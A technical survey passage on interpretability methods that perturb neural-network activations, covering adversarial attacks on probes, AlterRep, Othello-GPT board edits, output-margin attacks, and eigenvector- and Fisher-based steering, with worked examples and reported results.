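Here Π moves any entry that is more than ε from its starting value back to that limit. The allowed region is a cube, called an L∞ ball. An L2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the change and moves along the gradient rather than its signs. With a linear probe that chooses between two values, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so PGD ends up where FGSM does. With a nonlinear probe, PGD can change direction as the gradient changes. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, including versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically.

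These attacks work with any differentiable probe, so the property need not lie along a straight direction. But they don't guarantee a minimal edit, as LEACE does, and their results depend heavily on ε. Davies and colleagues tried four values and chose 0.1. Below 0.1, only a few predictions changed, and at 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage. Canby and colleagues found that FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack behaved similarly, and that the attacks with the largest effect on a model's task were stronger than those that best balanced completeness against selectivity.

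### AlterRep

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a linear counterpart, AlterRep, which needs no gradient steps. It starts from the perpendicular directions w₁, …, w_m that INLP finds for a property with two values. Let h_N be what remains of h after projecting those directions out. If each wᵢ has length 1, the two edited activations are

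h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

Each of INLP's classifiers then classifies h⁺ as positive and h⁻ as negative. With α = 1, the edit flips the sign of any component that points the wrong way and leaves the others unchanged. A larger α also lengthens all the components.

Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater" because the verb is outside the clause "the officers love". If BERT uses that boundary, an edit that marks the verb as inside the clause should make "are" more likely, and the opposite edit should make "is" more likely. To avoid altering grammatical number directly, they found the directions from past-tense sentences, whose verbs do not show agreement. They removed 8 directions, set α to 4, and edited one layer at a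 time.

Every layer encoded the boundary, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed predictions for other types. The paired edits make this stronger evidence than a single edit would be, because both leave h_N unchanged and add a component of the same length. Any effect of the unusual length should therefore be much the same for both.

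### One probe, opposite verdicts

Different attacks on the same probe can lead to different conclusions about whether a network uses a property. Suppose the activation (h₁, h₂) is (1, 1), the probe's score is h₁ + 3·h₂, and a positive score means plural. The network produces a plural verb if h₁ is positive and a singular verb if h₁ is negative.

The score starts at 4. An L2 attack moves along (1, 3), the direction that lowers the score fastest, and reaches 0 at

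(1, 1) − 0.4·(1, 3) = (0.6, −0.2)

An attack that goes slightly further flips the probe's prediction, but h₁ is still about 0.6, so the verb stays plural. FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, so it lowers both coordinates equally. It flips the probe's prediction once ε is just above 1. Both coordinates are then just below 0, so the verb becomes singular.

| Edit | New activation | Probe's score | Verb |
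|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 4 | plural |
| L2 attack, just strong enough | about (0.6, −0.2) | just below 0 | plural |
| FGSM, just strong enough | both just below 0 | just below 0 | singular |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | (0.2, −1.4) | −4 | plural |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | (−1, −5) | −16 | singular |

The two attacks move the activation by similar distances, 1.26 for L2 and 1.41 for FGSM. But a researcher would conclude from the L2 attack that the network ignores number, and from FGSM that it uses number. The L2 attack would also flip the verb, but only at a length of about 3.16.

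Which attack gives the right result depends on what the coordinates encode. If both encode number, as in the two-unit network, the network uses number, and the L2 attack fails to detect this because it mostly changes h₂. If only h₂ encodes number, and h₁ encodes something else that happened to be correlated with number in the probe's training data, the arithmetic is the same, but the network does not use number and the FGSM result is misleading.

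### A null result and its reversal

This problem arose in *What if This Modified That?*, where Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested whether BERT models use syntax. Their probes predicted either each word's depth in the sentence's parse tree or the distance between two words in the tree. They set no limit ε and let gradient descent change the activation until the probe's loss had stopped improving for 5,000 updates.

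The sentences were ambiguous, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. Both parses are valid, so each edit targeted a structure that the sentence could have. There were 243 sentences of this type and 60 of another, in which the missing word could be a noun or an adverb.

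In a BERT model trained to fill in missing words, attacks on a three-layer distance probe had the predicted effect. Editing any of layers 4 to 21 toward the plural parse gave plural words a significantly higher probability than editing the same layer toward the singular parse. Attacks on the depth probe had no consistent effect. A BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions responded little to attacks on any of the probes. When asked who was desperate in "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", its answer depended more on which layer was edited than on which parse was chosen. The researchers suggested that this model may not use syntax, but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

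Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found evidence that BERT's activations hold redundant copies of syntactic information. They pointed out that if a probe reads one copy of the parse and the network reads another, as can happen in the two-unit network, the attack leaves the network's copy unchanged because the probe's gradient there is zero. To look for such copies, they split BERT's 768-entry activations in half and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the parse tree. For the question-answering model, the halves carried 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information), almost all of the information in the whole activation, which carried 2.8.

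Their remedy was a *dropout probe*, which is trained on a different random part of the activation each time and so must learn to use every copy of the feature. In the example above, this would push the probe towards equal weights, giving the score h₁ + h₂. An L2 attack then moves (1, 1) straight towards (0, 0), and the verb flips as soon as the probe's prediction does.

Unlike the earlier attacks, attacks on dropout probes changed the question-answering model's output according to the parse. In the word-filling model, even attacks on the depth probe now had a clear effect. But dropout probes also rely more on properties correlated with syntax, so damage to those properties could explain part of the larger effect. Tucker and colleagues also improved the question-answering model's performance by editing its activations towards the correct parse, which is more persuasive evidence, as with repairing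 a misrepresentation.

A null result can also arise when the attack changes the probe's prediction without changing the property in any way that affects the later layers. This is easy with high-dimensional activations because many small changes add up in the probe's score. If a linear probe has 768 weights of size 0.1, changing each entry of the activation by only 0.1 can shift the score by 768 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 7.7. The later layers may depend on quite different directions in the activation and barely respond.

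An attack can change the attacked probe's prediction without changing the copy of the feature that the network uses, so researchers check the edit with separately trained probes. If these still predict the old value, the attack has failed, and the network's output is not evidence of whether it uses the feature. If they predict the new value and the output stays the same, that is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use the feature, although the new probes may also have missed a copy that it does use.

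### Fourteen word relations

Davies and colleagues used FGSM to measure what they call a model's *competence*, meaning how far it relies on the properties that determine the right answer and ignores the rest. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on 14 tasks, each based on one relation between words. One task was to name a thing's category, as in "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light", where the answer is "device". For each task, they attacked the final-layer activation 14 times, once for each relation. If the model were fully competent, only the attack on the task's own relation would change its predictions.

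The two models were almost equally accurate, at 0.310 and 0.309, but BERT's average competence was higher, at 0.381 compared with 0.334 for RoBERTa. Both competence scores are far above 1/14, or about 0.07, which a model would get if every attack changed all its predictions. Davies and colleagues conclude that the models are partly competent but also rely on irrelevant relations, which might explain why small changes to a prompt can disrupt their predictions.

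The scale makes these scores look better than they are. A model that never responded to any attack would score 13/14, or about 0.93, because it would pass all 13 tests with irrelevant relations. BERT's score of 0.381 implies that only 33–41% of its predictions stayed the same when irrelevant relations were attacked. BERT may use those relations, or the attacks may have damaged the activation in general. Either would lower the competence score, so we can't tell from the score which happened.

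Using the final layer adds another difficulty. The probe received the final-layer activation at the gap and the activation of a candidate word, and learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Attacking the probe is therefore close to attacking the answer itself. The benefit of the final layer is that no later layer can restore the original information.

### Board states in Othello-GPT

Some of the best evidence from probe attacks comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares,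 such as "A4", with no board or rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, but nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so their accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probes alone.

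The researchers then attacked the nonlinear probes to change the colour of one disc. They used plain gradient descent on h at the last position:

h′ = h − α · ∇L(h, B′)

Here B′ is the board with the one disc changed. A single edit tended not to last, because later layers also take in information from earlier positions, which still represent the old board. In one example, the disc had reverted by the next layer. The attack was therefore repeated at each layer from the fourth onwards.

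Li and colleagues compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions. They counted both the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. They ran 1,000 tests with boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 with unreachable boards. The table also includes later tests from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

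| Average errors per test | No edit | Gradient attack | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The attack had no information about legal moves and changed the activation only until the probe decoded a different board. The network's predictions then matched the legal moves for that board almost perfectly. General damage, or a change that affected only the probe, could hardly produce such a specific result. However, because the edits covered five layers, the experiment does not show where the network uses the board representation.

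Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues showed that this result came from the labels used to train the probes. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

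The colour of a disc depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is, so reading it is like telling whether two units agree, which requires a nonlinear probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board, even in a one-layer version of the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board's layout, which suggests that the finding isn't specific to one architecture.

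Instead of repeated gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. This worked at least as well. So the success of the original attack was good evidence that the network uses the board, but poor evidence about how the network stores it, because an attack can work if the probe's gradient merely overlaps with the directions that the network reads.

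For positions late in the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the whole board. They suggest that the network may have simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. When they edited the board in 1,000 such positions, the predictions still followed the edit, with an average of only 0.11 errors. An edit can therefore control the output even when the network may have another way to compute it.

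### Attacking the output directly

A probe attack can miss because the probe and the network read different directions. *Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention* (HDMI), a method from Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoids this by taking its gradient from the network's own output. The researcher names a source token σ, such as "is", and a target token τ, such as "are". HDMI then changes h to increase the margin between their logits:

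margin(h) = logit_τ(h) − logit_σ(h)

The attack increases the margin by gradient ascent, with h_(t+1) = h_t + α · ∇margin(h_t). If several tokens are acceptable, such as "are" and "were", the margin can use the sum of their logits. In the example with the probe h₁ + 3·h₂, an attack on the output would change only h₁ and flip the verb immediately.

At the final layer, the best edit has a simple formula. The logits there are Wh + b, where each row of the *unembedding matrix* W belongs to one token. Let w_τ and w_σ be the rows for the two tokens, and let d = w_τ − w_σ. Adding a vector δ to h changes the margin by d·δ. If δ can be at most ε long, the product is largest when δ points along d:

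δ = ε · d/‖d‖, which raises the margin by ε‖d‖

Choosing a push only to raise the target's logit can reduce its margin over the source's logit. For example, if w_σ = 2·w_τ, a push along w_τ raises the source's logit twice as fast as the target's. HDMI therefore also lowers the source's logit.

At earlier layers, the gradient has to pass back through the rest of the network. A variant for editing text also passes the gradient back from later tokens to earlier ones. When this variant was used to replace "was" with "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", it changed the activation before the pronoun, which produced "Today, we were upset and left the room."

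Khorasani and colleagues evaluate HDMI using separately trained probes instead of the generated text. HDMI balanced completeness and selectivity better than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of their tests.

### Why a chosen effect cannot show prior use

The formula for the final layer guarantees that the margin will rise for every input and for any two tokens with different rows, even if the network is untrained. The same calculation would raise "banana" relative to "is". The rise is therefore no evidence of whether the network had been using grammatical number, or anything else a researcher might call d. Because the direction was chosen to raise the margin, seeing the margin rise only confirms that the calculation was right.

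A gradient-based attack can change the output mainly through a unit that never varies on real inputs. In the network with the output 2·h₁ + 10·h₅, h₁ encodes the subject's number and h₅ is always 0 on real inputs. For a plural subject, h₁ is 1 and the output is 2. The shortest edit that reduces the output to 0 changes h₁ to 0.96 and h₅ to −0.19, so almost all the change is in h₅. A slightly larger edit in the same direction makes the verb singular, although a probe on h₁ would still classify the subject as plural.

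Checking the edited activation with probes, as Khorasani and colleagues do, rules out this case but doesn't remove the circularity at the final layer. If a network usually chooses the right verb, its final activations already differ along d between singular and plural subjects, because that difference produces the choice. So a probe trained to predict the subject's number can succeed by detecting the network's choice of verb. When HDMI changes that choice, the probe's prediction changes too, whether the network based the choice on the subject or on the nearest noun.

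An attack can also change an output through features that have little to do with it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks that represent more classes than they have dimensions, so the classes' directions overlap. It proved that the best attack on the margin between two classes changes each input entry in proportion to its overlap with w_k − w_j, the difference between those classes' vectors. The attack therefore changes even entries that are evidence only for some third class. In networks with 6 to 90 classes, the attacks found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with 0 for random changes.

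Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, saw something similar in a brief test on LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. They used PGD to change an image so that the model would name a different class. They then compared the model's activations before and after using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. The coefficients of hundreds of directions usually changed, and the directions with the largest changes had no obvious connection to the new class. Image changes that worked with one prompt often failed with another.

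A probe attack is less circular because its direction comes from labels for the property, and the output may not change. Researchers can also make an attack on the output less circular by testing effects they did not optimise. For instance, they could compute a direction at an early layer from "is" and "are", then test whether it also changes "has" to "have" and "itself" to "themselves" in new sentences.

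## Perturbing along eigenvectors

A gradient-based attack needs a target, such as a new probe answer or output token, but eigenvectors provide directions to push without one. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix A if Av = λv, which means that A only scales v, by the eigenvalue λ. The matrices below are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so each has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors that can be ranked by eigenvalue. The matrix can come from the activations, from the network's derivatives, or from the derivatives of a separately trained predictor, and this source determines what a push along the top eigenvector can show.

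### Where activations vary

The covariance matrix of the activations is

C = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

where μ is the mean activation. For a unit vector v, the variance of v·h is vᵀCv. It is largest along the top eigenvector of C, called the first *principal component*. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses neither labels nor the network's output.

Pushing activations along a principal component can clearly change a model's output. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction found by PCA reliably changed the language that several model families wrote in, although the best layer varied. Removing the direction sometimes had a strong effect too, but did not completely erase the language's identity. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the activations of two language models as many local clusters, each with its own mean and directions of variation. Moving an activation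 towards a cluster's mean promoted a broad topic, and pushing it along the cluster's directions of variation often promoted a narrower topic within that one.

High variance does not guarantee a large effect on the output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions account for 90% of the variance after block 3 (a block is an attention layer with its feed-forward layer). Keeping only those two dimensions ruined the model's predictions.

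### Where the output is sensitive

The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, so a small push δ changes the output by about Jδ. The squared length of that change is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

A push of a given length changes the output most when it points along the top eigenvector of JᵀJ. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are also called the right singular vectors of J.

If the output is a list of logits, JᵀJ counts a change in the logit of an absurd token as much as a change in that of a likely one. The Fisher form, JᵀHJ, corrects this. Suppose a push changes the logit of each token y by c_y, and p_y is the token's probability before the push. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is then

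KL = log(Σ p_y · exp(c_y)) − Σ p_y · c_y

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of the c_y plus half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves half the variance. In matrix form,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀHJδ, with H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. (Some papers stop J at the last activation and include the unembedding matrix in H, which gives the same product.)

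This approximation is accurate for small pushes. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested it on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the prediction, with a median of 1.000.

The Fisher form also depends on how confident the model is. If only "is" and "are" are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and a push changes their logit difference by c, then KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p)c². The same push produces about 25 times as much KL at even odds as at 99 to 1. A low Fisher sensitivity may therefore mean only that the model already gave one answer a high probability, which the logit difference would show.

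Some directions have no first-order effect on the logits. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ change the logits equally under the linear approximation, however large v₀ is. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to prove that, when such a v₀ exists and under the same approximation, an effect on the output is not enough to identify the vector that caused it.

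### Variation times sensitivity

Consider an activation with three uncorrelated coordinates and a network with two outputs, 3·h₂ and 10·h₃.

| Coordinate | Variance on real inputs | Diagonal entry of JᵀJ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| h₃ | 0 | 100 | 0 |

PCA ranks h₁ first, but perturbing h₁ doesn't change the output. The Jacobian ranks h₃ first, and a perturbation of length 1 along it changes the output by 10, but h₃ never varies on real inputs, so it is a dormant direction. Only h₂ both varies on real inputs and affects the output. A researcher who used PCA or the Jacobian alone would pick a coordinate that the network doesn't use.

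The product also has the advantage of not depending on units. If we replace h₂ by a coordinate ten times as large and adjust the next layer to match, its variance becomes 100 and its sensitivity 0.09, but the product is still 9. The eigenvectors of C and JᵀJ can change under this rescaling, even though the network computes the same thing.

Multiplying entry by entry can mislead when coordinates are correlated. Suppose two coordinates are always equal, each has variance 1, and the output is h₁ − h₂. The product is 1 for each coordinate, but the output is always 0 because the two contributions cancel. The general formula is JCJᵀ, the covariance that natural variation produces in the output if the network is approximately linear. It gives 9 for the three-coordinate example and 0 for this one.

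*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) turns this idea into a two-step procedure. The first step applies PCA, drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to variance 1. The second step finds the singular vectors of the Jacobian to the next layer and drops those with almost no influence on that layer. In the three-coordinate example, the first step removes h₃ and the second removes h₁. In the cancelling example, the first step removes the difference between the coordinates and the second removes their sum, so no directions are left. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) sets out the theory behind the procedure and proves that in a deep linear network the resulting directions align with the principal components of the output.

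*Variance Is Not Importance* also defines importance as variance times sensitivity. It found that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was roughly equal in all 768 dimensions, and inferred that importance must be spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance is as concentrated as the variance, so the failure of the two-dimensional projection needs another explanation. Losing the remaining 10% of the variance may be enough to ruin the predictions, or the network may be most sensitive to a direction on the same tokens where activations vary along it, which averaging variance and sensitivity separately would hide.

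A network's sensitivity to a direction can also be related to how much its activations vary along that direction. *From Stories to Features* (2026) pushed activations along about 1,000 directions per block and measured the gain of the feed-forward layers, which is positive when a layer amplifies the push and negative when it shrinks it. At block 22, the gain was about −0.03 for principal components and concept directions, but about −0.12 for random directions. Activations on real text vary less along random directions, so a random direction may be an unfairly weak baseline.

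### Sensitivity depends on the input and the reader

J is different for every input, so researchers who want one set of directions have to average over inputs, and the average can describe almost no individual input. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) reports an example in PolarBERT, a transformer trained on simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, from which a small network, the direction head, predicts where the neutrino came from.

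One axis accounted for 98% of the direction head's total sensitivity across events, but 0% for the median event. The head's response was almost flat for most events, so a sensitive minority determined the total. The axis partly aligned with the first two principal components (cosines of 0.62 and 0.52) but matched neither.

A sparse autoencoder also yielded directions that reliably indicated physical properties. One was active on bright events with little noise. Removing it increased the direction head's error by only 0.034°, about the same as the 0.024° from removing unrelated directions that were active equally often. Replacing the whole activation with its average moved the prediction by 56°.

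The researchers then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how wrong the first head would be. Removing the bright-event direction substantially raised the predicted error, multiplying one plus the error in degrees by about 1.36. The top axis of this head's Jacobian accounted for 78% of the total sensitivity and 77% of the median event's. The second head therefore relied on a feature that the first head did not use, although both received the same activation. The covariance matrix could not have revealed this difference, because it is identical for both heads.

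Averaging J instead of JᵀJ can hide even more. If the derivative is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, the average of J is 0 but the average of JᵀJ is 1. This is a risk with the *Jacobian lens*, which *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses to interpret directions. The lens averages the Jacobian of the final residual stream over prompts and positions, then multiplies by the unembedding matrix to get one vector per vocabulary token. The tokens whose vectors have the largest inner products with a direction indicate what that direction makes the model more likely to write.

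A Jacobian from a single prompt avoids this problem but may not work for other prompts. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses one to steer a model. It computes a Jacobian for "The Golden Gate" with the network's nonlinear parts held fixed, applies this Jacobian to the embeddings of a new phrase, and adds the result to an intermediate activation. After "Here is a painting of the", the model wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge.

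### Gradient outer products and Recursive Feature Machines

The matrices C and JᵀJ need no labels, so their eigenvectors may not correspond to any property a researcher cares about. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) starts from a predictor f that has been trained to detect a chosen concept:

M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

The top eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions along which the concept score changes most. Engineers already used the matrix, which *Gradient-informed basis adaptation for Legendre Chaos expansions* (2016) describes as a way to find a function's *active subspace*, the few directions that account for most of the function's variation.

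For a linear probe with weights w, the gradient is always w, so M = wwᵀ and the top eigenvector is the probe's direction. A nonlinear predictor can identify more than one direction. For example, when the property is whether two random ±1 units agree, the predictor f = h₁·h₂ has the gradient (h₂, h₁), and M is the identity matrix. Both directions matter equally, and no single push produces agreement on every input.

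The *Recursive Feature Machine* (RFM) learns the predictor and M together. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied it to language models. The predictor scores a new activation by comparing it with labelled ones, using the similarity

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. M starts as the identity, so all directions count equally. The algorithm fits the predictor by kernel ridge regression, computes M from the predictor's gradients, and repeats with the new M. Each round gives more weight to differences along directions that affected the previous predictor. To steer, the researchers take the top eigenvector at each layer and add a multiple of it at every token position.

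They compared RFM with linear and logistic regression, PCA, and the difference between class means. One task was to make Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B rewrite Python programs in JavaScript when the prompt asked only for a restatement. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5, and RFM scored best overall. PCA produced no valid translations. They also manually tested 15 of the programs rated 5, and 14 ran and passed at least five test cases. On translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

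RFM can also learn from graded labels. It used Amazon reviews with one to five stars to find a direction that raised or lowered the ratings in generated reviews, including to intermediate values. In a test with ambiguous names, steering towards the American football player Cam Newton with the RFM direction made Llama answer questions about "Newton" with facts about him. With the PCA direction, Llama described Newton as a basketball champion, and with the linear regression direction, it said he invented the first baseball. These examples are hand-picked, but they illustrate how a direction can move the output roughly towards a concept without isolating it.

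The advantage was less consistent for detecting concepts. On one test of hallucinated answers, the best single-layer RFM was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for logistic regression. On a more general version of the test, RFM scored 82.0% and logistic regression 71.0%.

It is not obvious why RFM directions should steer the language model, because M contains the gradients of the predictor, not of the language model. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the direction that best separates two classes can be very different from the one that turns a member of one class into its counterpart in the other. English and Chinese texts are easy to tell apart by their characters, but that does not explain why adding the same vector should translate one into the other. Successful steering, like a successful probe attack, doesn't show that the later layers relied on the direction before the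 perturbation.

### Fisher-corrected steering

Suppose a researcher wants to raise a concept score by ρ while changing the rest of the output as little as possible. Let q be the gradient of the score with respect to h, and let G = JᵀHJ. Minimising ½ δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = ρ gives

δ = ρ · G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

If G is the identity, this is an ordinary push along q. In practice G is nearly singular, so researchers add a small multiple of the identity before inverting it.

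For example, let q = (1, 1), let G have diagonal entries 1 and 9, and let ρ = 1. The ordinary push is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted KL divergence of 1.25. The corrected push, (0.9, 0.1), raises the score by the same amount with a predicted divergence of 0.45.

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", to "running", and to "ran". They steered each sentence until the new forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the old and new forms, then measured the KL divergence among all other tokens. They recomputed G as the activation moved on GPT-2 but approximated it on the two larger models. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's divergence to that of the corrected method, at all tested layers of GPT-2 and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

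| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Same procedure with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five other methods, chosen for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The second row isolates G's contribution, which was modest on GPT-2 and no longer significant in the deepest tested layers of the two larger models. G was also highly uneven. On GPT-2, its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, was 2–17% of the number of dimensions for a typical context, depending on the layer.

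Picozzi found a larger benefit from correction. Across 216 prompts, uncorrected paths accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as corrected ones for the same change in the objective. In all 24 settings tested, a corrected update learned from four prompts also shifted the output on unseen prompts in the intended direction on average. When the two kinds of update had the same effect on the original prompts, the uncorrected update disturbed reference texts about 3 to 6 times as much as the corrected one.

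Picozzi's ablation results are more relevant than his steering results for testing whether a network uses a feature. In 303 trials on Pythia-410M, he set one active feature of a sparse autoencoder to zero and measured the resulting KL divergence. The prediction ½ δᵀGδ had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured effects, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation. Because δ here removes a value that the feature actually took, the prediction combines natural size with sensitivity, as in the three-coordinate example.

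The corrected steering push is not tied to natural values in this way. It is weighted towards directions that otherwise have little effect on the output, and in the small example it is longer than the ordinary push (0.91 compared with 0.71). G contains no information about which activations occur on real inputs, so a push with few side effects may still produce an activation that the network would never compute.

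### Where the local approximation fails

All these formulas based on J describe small pushes, but changing a feature from singular to plural may require a large one. For example, suppose the output is h − 1 when h is above 1 and 0 otherwise. At h = 0 the derivative is 0, so the Jacobian predicts no effect, but a push of 3 raises the output to 2.

The prediction error in Picozzi's steering experiments grew with the size of the push. The corrected method's measured advantage was 0.918 times its predicted advantage for the smallest of three pushes and 0.755 times for the largest.

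In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) studied changes to input embeddings instead of later activations. They took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and replaced one token at a time to get 50 variants of each. The Fisher form at one message had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the actual change in output from one version to another. Adding up small steps along the straight line between the two versions raised this to 0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.91 for GPT-2.

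GPT-2 was about four times as sensitive halfway along that line as at the ends. The halfway points are not embeddings of any real token, so an edit that stops there can produce effects that no real input would. The calculation along the line also takes more compute than running the model on both messages, so for a particular edit it is simpler to make the edit and measure the result.

The most detailed comparison of small and large pushes comes from a study of a *world model*, a network that predicts how an environment will change. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) examines a world model that simulates two discs bouncing in a box and stores their state in 192 numbers. Chen and Liu had earlier found four directions through which a single edit could change a disc's velocity and redirect the next 12 predicted steps. The new paper examines where the edit goes after it enters the network.

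The difference between the edited and unedited states left the original four-dimensional subspace almost at once. After one step, only 0.8–13.7% of the squared difference lay there, compared with about 2% for four random directions. Chen and Liu then multiplied the four directions by the network's Jacobian at each step. The resulting subspace held 87–97% of the difference after one step and 88–98% after twelve. Restarting the network from the state this calculation predicted preserved most of the edit's later effect. Projecting out the original four directions at a later step would therefore miss most of the edit.

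They also computed the Jacobian from the state to the next eight predicted steps and used it to predict the effects of 52 pushes, each a tenth as long as the full edit. Predicted and measured effects had median rank correlations above 0.999. For the full edit, however, the median error of the linear prediction ranged from 19% to 116% of the actual change, depending on the network and the type of edit, where predicting no change would give an error of 100%.

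### Models of the visual brain

Networks that perform equally well can have very different sensitive directions. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, compared image networks that predicted brain-scan activity in human visual areas about equally well, each through a trained linear readout. For each network, they computed the Jacobian from the image's pixels to the predicted responses of 50 small brain regions. They call the span of its top singular vectors the network's *perturbation subspace*.

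These subspaces barely overlapped between standard networks, and the cosine between their leading directions was near zero. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had more similar subspaces, and perturbations computed on one transferred better to others. These networks also needed larger perturbations, which changed images in recognisable ways. For example, raising the predicted response of a face-selective area made an image more face-like, whereas perturbations on standard networks looked like noise.

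McNeal and Ratan Murty perturbed images rather than activations. Their Jacobian covers the whole path from pixels to predicted response, so it cannot show which internal feature is responsible for the effect. It does show that a network can be much more sensitive to one direction than to others, even when that direction reflects nothing that equally accurate networks share. Whether the recognisable changes would affect real brains remains to be tested.

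### Graph eigenvectors in a shortest-path transformer

Researchers can also use eigenvectors to explain a network without perturbing along them. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs with up to 10 nodes. One transformer reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs. The researchers compared its activations for a graph's edges with eigenvectors of the Laplacian of the graph's *line graph*, a matrix computed from the graph alone. The line graph records which edges share a node. Edges that were close together in the activations also tended to be close together in the eigenvectors, with a correlation of 0.92.

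The researchers then wrote an algorithm that uses the eigenvectors. At each step, it picks the edge at the current node that is closest, in eigenvector coordinates, to any edge at the target node. The algorithm was 99.32% accurate. They also reasoned that the transformer would need at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges (up to 45). Networks with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, while one with 32 learned it only when they limited the graphs to 25 edges or fewer.

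But they did not intervene on the activations, so the evidence that the transformer uses these coordinates is indirect. Any good representation of the graph might place nearby edges close together and so correlate with the eigenvectors. Two algorithms that are both right 99% of the time will agree on nearly every graph. And a network with 32 dimensions might fail for lack of capacity, regardless of the algorithm.

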